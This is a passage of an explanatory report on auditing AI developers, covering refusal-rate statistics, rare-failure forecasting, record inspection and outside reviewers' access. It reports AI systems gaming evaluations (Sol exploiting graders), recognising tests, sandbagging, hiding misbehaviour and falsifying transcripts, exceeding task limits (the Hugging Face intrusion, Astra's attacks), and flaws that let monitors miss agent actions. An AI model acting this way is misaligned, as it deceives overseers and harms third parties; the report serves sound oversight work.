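A developer's good record does not justify that belief either. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all *n* earlier projects. For someone who starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If the invented developer's last five models all met Claim A, the chance that the next one does is 6/7, or 86%. The real figure is probably lower, because the formula assumes that the new model is the same kind of product as the old ones.

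A developer cannot reach very high reliability by finding failures and fixing them. Programmers tend to find the most common faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A fix may also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. This risk is greater for a learned model, because retraining changes weights that many behaviours share. If the developer retrains the model after a failed test, the auditor should restart the test count from zero, with new requests.

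These arguments have influenced practice but have not ended the use of statistics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends statistical testing but states that this can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a reliability figure holds only for the environment in which testers measured it, and that nobody knew how to convert it to a figure for another environment. For Claim A, a refusal rate measured on English requests should therefore not be quoted for other languages.

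### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Some researchers now try to estimate how often rare failures occur from samples too small to contain any. They can do this because two requests that a model refuses when a tester tries them once may still differ in how likely they are to work, with one succeeding once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance of success a request's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise in a regular pattern as the sample grows. Suppose that the strongest request in 100 works once in 10⁶ tries and the strongest in 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in sample size, it reaches 2.67 for 10,000 requests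 and 1.78 for 100,000. The strongest request in 100,000 would then work about 1.7% of the time, far more often than any request in the original sample. The real method transforms the ten highest values in the sample so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fits a line through them.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the strongest of 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time.

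Accuracy to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look harder but too coarse to confirm Claim A. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten requests happen to be the strongest, and Jones and colleagues checked them over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every possible harmful answer took too much computation. They also assumed that future requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

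Angell and colleagues dealt with the expense. They altered the model's internal activity to make a version more willing to give harmful answers, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered version gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as only a thousandth of a failure. Suppose it gives 50 such answers in 500 tries:

(50 × 1/1,000) ÷ 500 = 0.0001

The auditor has found from 500 tries that the original model would give a harmful answer once in 10,000. On the models tested, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the method requires the model's weights, so an auditor with the usual access at AAL-1 or AAL-2 would need special permission to use it.

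*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of extreme behaviour from the model's answers alone. The researchers generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, and vary them to get answers that are more extreme still. If a tenth of the prompts survive each of three rounds, the final behaviour has a probability of about one in 1,000. The method gave estimates with as few as 200 queries, on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers tried it only on extremely long or repetitive answers, which a computer can measure easily. Their prompts come from a mathematical recipe, and they say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

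Auditors also need a way to compare such methods, including those that sometimes estimate a probability of exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that still works for zero estimates and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The heavier penalty seems right for safety work, where an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

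### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It counts how often the new answers show each kind of bad behaviour, uses those counts to predict the model's behaviour after release, and later checks the predictions. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, it registered predictions for 20 kinds of behaviour in advance.

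The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. OpenAI registered its predictions in advance, which makes this better evidence than most self-reported results, although it also checked the predictions itself.

In its current form, the method could not test Claim A, because OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Suppose one message in 100,000 to the invented developer's model is a dangerous request, and the model answers one in 1,000 of those. Dangerous answers would then make up one message in 100 million. The auditor would have to pick the dangerous requests out of the logs and replay only those, and even a very large log might not contain 3,000 of them.

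Outside auditors rarely get such logs because the conversations are private. OpenAI tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with the company's own recent data. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy for an auditor who would otherwise have to invent every conversation.

### Under-elicitation

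A test can also miss a danger because the tester did not try hard enough, a problem called under-elicitation. If Angell and colleagues had stopped after one answer to each request, they would have missed most of the requests that eventually worked.

In tests of dangerous abilities, elicitation includes giving the model suitable tools, clear instructions and several tries. It may also include removing safeguards, because evaluators cannot learn what a model knows from a refusal. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the finished model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model write and run code.

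These abilities affect what the auditor should count as a failure under Claim A. Some answers to dangerous requests are wrong or too vague to be useful, and a developer may want to count them as harmless. But the same model might give a much better answer to someone who asks follow-up questions or connects it to a search engine. The auditor should know how well the model can perform before counting a poor answer as harmless.

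Elicitation has no natural end, because nobody can prove that a more skilled tester would have found nothing more. The auditor can at least report the hours spent, the methods tried, the access she had and whether the results were still improving when she stopped. If the second week doubled the number of successful attacks, the first week's result was too low, and a third week might be worth paying for.

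### Models that recognise a test

More attempts do not help if the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. Suppose the invented developer's model detects and refuses every test request, but answers 1% of dangerous requests from customers. The auditor would get no dangerous answers whether she made 3,000 attempts or 3 million. The rate in use would be ten times the 0.1% bound she calculated from 3,000 attempts.

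OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled real conversations as evaluations 5.4% of the time and replayed conversations 5.1% of the time. It labelled traditional evaluations, most of which use artificial tasks, as evaluations almost 100% of the time. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not act on it. But OpenAI found the same pattern when it searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested or watched. Realistic requests, ideally adapted from real conversations, therefore seem well worth the extra effort for Claim A.

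A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to whether it has recognised a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor did. Further analysis inside and outside the company suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that this has not yet distorted the results much, but he expects future models to get better at recognising tests and to say so less often. If he is right, a fall in such remarks would not show that models recognise fewer tests, and auditors would need white-box methods to detect that recognition inside the model.

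Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mostly threatens tests of ability, where a model might hide its skill at designing weapons or breaking into computers so that the developer releases it with fewer restrictions. A model might similarly distort a refusal test by refusing more often than usual, or by giving a useless answer that the auditor scores as harmless.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no rate of sandbagging, and a rate would be hard to interpret because it could include only detected cases. An auditor can look for indirect signs, such as a model failing easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones of the same kind, doing worse when the task is obviously a test, or scoring well below the trend for similar models. These signs can all have innocent explanations, so they are better grounds for investigating further than for concluding that the model is sandbagging.

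Sol cheated and hid some of its misbehaviour, and OpenAI shared incidents that included attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence. METR took some comfort from how easy this behaviour was to detect, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. A future model that appeared to misbehave much less might worry METR more, since it could have learned to avoid being caught. The argument has some force, but a developer could reasonably ask what evidence would then count in the developer's favour. METR answers that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems, because tests before release cannot settle the question.

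### One model, three scores

METR's evaluation of Sol also shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

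Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built tricks into its early submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade its work. METR calculated the result under three rules:

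| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure |

The same runs therefore put Sol either roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, Transformer's comparison for the lowest figure, or far beyond any reliable measurement. Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating has a drawback. Counting such an attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

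METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend to judge that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. Their agreement gave OpenAI the right to review the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

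Claim A could produce a similar dispute. Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 requests and gets 2,985 clear refusals and 15 partial answers. If partial answers count as refusals, there are no failures and the model passes. If they count as failures, the observed rate is 0.5% and the upper limit is about 0.77%, nearly eight times what Claim A allows. If she discards them, 2,985 attempts remain, ten fewer than the exact minimum of 2,995, and the model narrowly fails. Whichever rule she chose beforehand, she should publish all the counts so that readers can apply a different one.

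## Inspecting records, controls and staff practice

Claim B is about what managers did on 400 occasions last year. To check it, the auditor has to read records, question staff and test the company's controls, because prompting the model cannot show what the managers did. Checking Claim A requires some of the same work, to establish which version of the model customers use.

### Examine, interview and test

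American federal agencies assess their security controls with SP 800-53A, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST divides the work into three methods:

- To examine is to read, observe or analyse something, such as a policy, a configuration file or a backup drill.
- To interview is to question people, one at a time or in groups.
- To test is to operate a control under set conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

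For Claim C, the auditor might examine the permission settings on the weight store, interview the engineer who changes them, and then try to copy a harmless file from the store with an unapproved account. No single method is enough. The settings may look right while an older rule overrides them, and the engineer may not know about that rule. A failed copy shows only that the account used could not copy the file by the route tried that day.

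NIST also grades the assessor's effort by depth, which is how closely she looks, and coverage, which is how much she looks at. Both use the same three grades.

| Grade | Depth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | High-level reading, general questions, and tests that need no knowledge of the internals | A representative sample, enough to show that the control exists and has no obvious errors |
| Focused | Closer study of chosen parts, more searching questions, and tests that use some knowledge of the internals | The sample and any especially important items, for more confidence that the control works as intended |
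| Comprehensive | Detailed analysis down to the implementation, probing questions, and tests that use full knowledge of the internals | A larger sample and the important items, enough to show that the control works consistently over time |

Depth and coverage can differ within one audit. An auditor who checks all 400 access grants for a signature has comprehensive coverage but only basic depth, and would miss a manager who approved his own request. For Claim B, it seems sensible to check every grant quickly and then study the unusual ones closely, such as emergency access or access for contractors.

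### What 59 clean records show

Auditors of company accounts often check a sample of records when there are too many to read. Suppose the auditor of Claim B does this. She first defines a deviation, which here is a grant where the approval is missing, comes from someone without authority, or dates from after the access began. She then draws grants at random. If 5% of all grants were deviations, the chance of drawing 59 without finding one would be:

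0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

That is just under 5%, so 59 clean records support a deviation rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. If she wants to tolerate one deviation, she has to add the chance of finding exactly one, and the sample grows to 93:

0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.05

As with the refusal tests, she should choose between the two plans before she starts.

A limit of 5% is loose for access to model weights. If 18 of the 400 grants were improper, a sample of 59 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. If only one were improper, perhaps a grant to a thief, the sample would miss it 85% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would need to draw 380 of the 400, and reading them all would take little more work. Sampling makes more sense for millions of routine log-ins, or for a claim that tolerates some deviations.

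Sampling is unsuitable for rare and important events. If the developer released six models last year and skipped its safety review for one of them, an auditor who examined three releases chosen at random would have an even chance of missing it. The auditor should examine every release, along with every major training run, serious incident and exception to policy. If each release takes two days to examine, all six would take twelve days.

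### Records that nobody made

An auditor cannot find access that was granted without an approval form by sampling the forms. She has to start from another record, such as the storage system's list of accounts, and check that each one was approved. She can also compare that list with the personnel department's list of people who have left, to see whether any of them still have access.

A review of a hacking incident at OpenAI included a check of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents (models that act through software) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test at OpenAI. The agents had coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,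 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they tested whether their collection of roughly 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, was complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The first batch of data had been much weaker, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for signs of intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first batch. The researchers revised their report significantly as the data improved. An auditor should therefore write the selection rule herself, or at least find out what it leaves out.

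The system under investigation in the incident had also tried to falsify its own records, a problem that bank auditors do not have. Agents researched ways to edit or delete their transcripts. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had run a different command from the one it appeared to run. The researchers found small, obvious fakes and no successful deletions, though they could not rule out deletion. A 6 October post listed in METR's *Updates* recommends treating the tools that record AI activity as security-critical. For Claim B, that means keeping the access log where neither the managers who grant access nor the company's models can change it.

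### Comparing policy with practice

To check whether staff follow a policy, the auditor can identify records that would show whether each promise was kept. Suppose the invented developer's framework promises that the head of safety will read the test results before approving a release. For each release, the auditor compares when the final results arrived, when the release was approved and when customers got the model. If the approval came before the results, the developer broke its promise. If the results arrived at 4:50 and the approval at 4:54, the order is correct, but four minutes is little time to read the results, so the auditor has good reason to ask what the head of safety read.

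Interviews help explain such records. Asking an engineer to demonstrate how she would request access to the weights usually reveals more than asking whether she follows the policy. Questioning several people separately about the last time someone departed from the rules also helps. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. All three came through the company, so none was a fully independent check on the others.

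Testing a control is often the most convincing way to check it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to attack the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. Reading the monitoring policy would probably not have revealed it. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

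### Repeating the developer's own evaluation

A developer's test results are records too, and the auditor can check them by running the test again. It is best to change one thing at a time:

1. Get the exact weights, prompts, tools, filters, settings and grading rules.
2. Run the developer's code unchanged and compare the results.
3. Grade a sample of the original answers by hand.
4. Write new questions of the same kind and run those.

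Rerunning the same code can expose mistakes and misreporting, and grading by hand can show that an automatic judge is too lenient. If the model does much worse on new questions, its training data may have included the old ones.

A test run honestly twice rarely gives identical results, so the auditor has to allow for chance. Suppose the developer reported one failure in 3,000 dangerous requests and the auditor finds nine in another 3,000. If the underlying failure rate were the same, each of the ten failures would be equally likely to occur in either run, and a split of nine to one or more uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. That is rare enough to justify asking whether a filter was on in one run and off in the other.

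The auditor should also ask for the results of every run, including unpublished ones. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 requests and the developer runs a 3,000-request test ten times, there is about a 40% chance that at least one run will show no failures, and an unscrupulous developer could publish only that run.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models, according to OpenAI. This can reveal problems that a company's own tests miss, but it doesn't check whether the company's published results are correct.

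Repeating a study exactly does not correct flaws in its design. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI models. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Asking the same people the same questions again would not have fixed these problems. The report also drew on internal evaluations and monitoring that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

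### Outside reviewers at frontier developers in 2026

METR lists two general risk assessment exercises for 2026, from February to March and from August to October. In the first, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" that ran without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

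The second exercise appears to be METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, published on 5 November, since the dates match. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR analysed internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which an outsider could not have learned from that report alone.

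In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that this is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

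ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

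The table compares these arrangements. The details of the November agreements come mostly from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length. A dash means the coverage gives no such term.

| Review | Access | Contact with staff | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, February to March | Best internal models and information the companies supplied | Staff who worked on the exercise | One month | Companies approved non-public details but not the final report |
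| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code and documentation, under escort | Some technical staff | Three weeks | A broad summary, with redactions that the reviewers could not disclose independently |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Nine researchers | Six days in three visits | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
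| METR on research speed at Anthropic | Internal data, including scores of unreleased models | Interviews with researchers | About 11 weeks | A public version with heavy redactions |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools, but no customer data, privileged material or certain details of model architecture | Much as between colleagues | – | No approval needed; limited redactions, on which METR may comment |
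| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; others through OpenAI | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints (saved versions of the model), logs and monitoring records from one training run | – | – | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
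| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI selects | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internals of models in training | – | – | Some findings as the work proceeds |

### Whom the reviewers may talk to

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's programme concerns assessors' contact with staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that interviews help assessors find their blind spots, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She says none can read the company's internal Slack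 messages. Tomek Korbak, a former employee who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face review, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Even if so, an employee who knows that access was granted without being recorded might not want the company to learn that she has talked to an assessor. OpenAI had also recently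 fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face review. Mowshowitz writes that the ostensible reason was improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration. He thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could make other staff more cautious.

Apollo cannot publish anything based on employees' remarks unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. A careful auditor would look for confirmation anyway, since one employee can be mistaken. The rule lets OpenAI withhold that confirmation, but Apollo may then report that OpenAI did so and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

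Companies have their own reasons for caution. CNA reports that they worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. For the monitoring review, METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. This protects the weights without restricting whom reviewers may talk to, so it seems to address the worry better than a list of approved staff would.

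### More records than people can read

Three researchers had six days to review the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours, and reading them all would take 65,000 hours.

The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages, and the researchers could check only part of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, but Sol's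 account did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately. They add that they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help, which is hard to dispute given the volume of material.

An auditor who has to work this way could at least measure how much her AI agents miss by planting 59 transcripts containing misbehaviour she knows about. If the agents flag all 59, the calculation used for access grants gives 95% confidence that they miss at most 5% of similar cases. They could still miss subtler misbehaviour. Using another developer's model for the agents would also reduce the risk that the model protects copies of itself.

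Volume is a problem for long engagements too. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established process, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people could easily check 400 access grants, but he is probably right that they could not audit a whole company at AAL-3.

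### Redactions and the right to publish

Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish, though unevenly. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report appeared in its system cards. In June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications staff still had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The four companies in the February-to-March exercise could not veto the public report, but any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its information. METR admits that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

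Anthropic's agreement with its resident METR team goes furthest. The company cannot block publication, and if it removes material that falls into one of the agreed categories, METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

However, a company that cannot block a conclusion may still be able to redact the evidence for it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on Anthropic's research speed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR complained that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He also said this study was separate from the new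 arrangement for embedded evaluators.

His argument is reasonable for a public document, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from everyone outside Anthropic and METR. Under AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the full report. Without such a body, METR may have high assurance about Anthropic's research speed, but readers of the public version must rely mainly on METR's reputation.

### How the access compares with the AALs

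This comparison is an interpretation of the published terms and considers only access. No assessor or company has awarded these grades. METR's February-to-March exercise appears to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because METR saw internal information but depended on the companies to select it. The Hugging Face review, the monitoring review and the study of research speed appear to meet AAL-2's grey-box condition, each for one subject. So do the plans for Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI. Goodfire may have white-box access to some models, but not to the company itself.

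METR's team inside Anthropic comes closest to AAL-3. Its tools and contact with staff resemble what that level requires, but AAL-3 also requires access to everything, and the agreement excludes some details of model architecture. None of the arrangements includes the hardware checks of AAL-4.

The other conditions are harder to meet. AAL-2 audits last for months, which rules out the six-day review and probably the six-week one. The AALs are also meant for whole companies, while most of these reviews covered a single incident, training run or safeguard. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments would therefore leave an equivalent of Claim B at OpenAI unexamined.

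## Inspecting the model's internals and training

An auditor can check the software that guards the weights by having a programmer read its code. Nobody can check Claim A that way, because the model's refusals depend on its weights, which no programmer can read like code. Auditors have several partial substitutes for code review, but most need more access than a customer gets.

| Evidence | Access needed | What it could add on Claim A |
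|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of possible next words | Some internal information | Requests that the model came close to answering |
| Written reasoning | The unedited text | Whether the model noticed that a request was dangerous, or that it was a test |
| Saved versions from training | The weights, or someone at the company to run them | The stage of training at which refusals weakened |
| Training data and rewards | The developer's data, code and records | Whether the test requests leaked into training |
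| Fine-tuning, or further training on a few examples | Permission to train a copy | What the model could tell someone who got past its refusals |
| Interpretability | The weights and the numbers computed inside the model | Whether the model internally distinguishes tests from real use |

### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for deeper access. An auditor who sees just the outputs can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. She cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows her tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

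With the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to a request would affect the answer, and use this to search for wordings that get past the model's refusals. Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model from such searches. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by searching this way on an open model and then trying the same wording on the closed ones.

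They also argue that a limited number of queries can reveal failures but can never rule them out without further assumptions. For example, the bound on the failure rate in Claim A assumes that the test requests resemble the requests the model receives in use. If auditors understood the computation inside a model, they might be able to show that a certain failure cannot happen. So far, researchers have explained this computation thoroughly enough only for simple tasks.

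Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can spend her time on something else.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the merits of black-box access. Querying a model works the same way whatever is inside it, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Claim A seems to be a clear case where an auditor needs deeper access, because a wrong conclusion could lead to many deaths.

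### Leaks and trade secrets

Developers object that deeper access could leak the weights or reveal how they train their models. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and propose three kinds of safeguard.

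One safeguard is an interface through which the auditor runs her analysis on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. She could first develop the analysis on a mock model. The interface is hard to make safe because some of the numbers she might request would let her reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to settle disputes about particular requests. Another safeguard is to have auditors work at the company's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. The last is a set of legal protections, including confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may leak more know-how than auditors would, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

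*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. The summaries would need checking, given the mistakes GPT-5.6 Sol made with the Hugging Face transcripts.

These safeguards answer the objection about weights fairly well. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor who learns an efficient training method will still know it after she leaves.

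### Probabilities and written reasoning

Before writing each word, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose the model refuses a dangerous request but had given "Sure" a 0.2% probability as the first word of its answer. An auditor would need about 500 attempts on average to see that opening, but she can read its probability from a single one. She can then concentrate on the requests where the refusal was least certain. A high probability of "Sure" is only a warning, since a model may start helpfully and still refuse.

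Written reasoning can help explain an action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of Astra, then the company's most capable released model, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra did so in 2 of 500.

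In a subset of runs that AISI examined, Astra considered the limits of its task in its reasoning every time, and often went ahead anyway. Someone who saw only the actions might conclude that it had not thought about those limits. Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not tell how far the result would apply to real systems.

However, a model's written reasoning is not a record of its computation. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced those decisions.

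### Checkpoints, training data and rewards

Developers save checkpoints of a model during training. An auditor can run the same test on each one to find out when a behaviour appeared. Suppose the invented developer's model fails once in 2,000 dangerous requests before further training in French and once in 500 afterwards. With 3,000 requests per checkpoint, the auditor would expect 1.5 failures before and 6 after. Chance could sometimes produce that difference, so she would need a larger test, but she would know which stage of training to investigate.

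An auditor can also compare the internal activity of two checkpoints. In one study, an AI agent did this for a model before and after fine-tuning, and it inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

Searching the training data can reveal problems at their source. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked in widely used datasets. For Claim A, the auditor would search for her own test requests, because a model trained on them might refuse those and little else. She could also count the refusal examples in each language. If there were 50,000 in English and 40 in Hindi, she should test Hindi heavily. But she will find only what she thinks to look for, and harmless-looking examples can combine to teach the model something harmful.

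Rewards deserve the same attention, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the scoring rules favour. For instance, OpenAI is fairly confident that its grading did not put significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. An outside auditor could check the claim by reading the grading code and a sample of scored runs, which would be much more convincing than the company's word.

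### Fine-tuning a copy

Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor can fine-tune a copy in a secure environment to learn what the model might reveal to someone who steals its weights, or to a customer the developer allows to fine-tune it.

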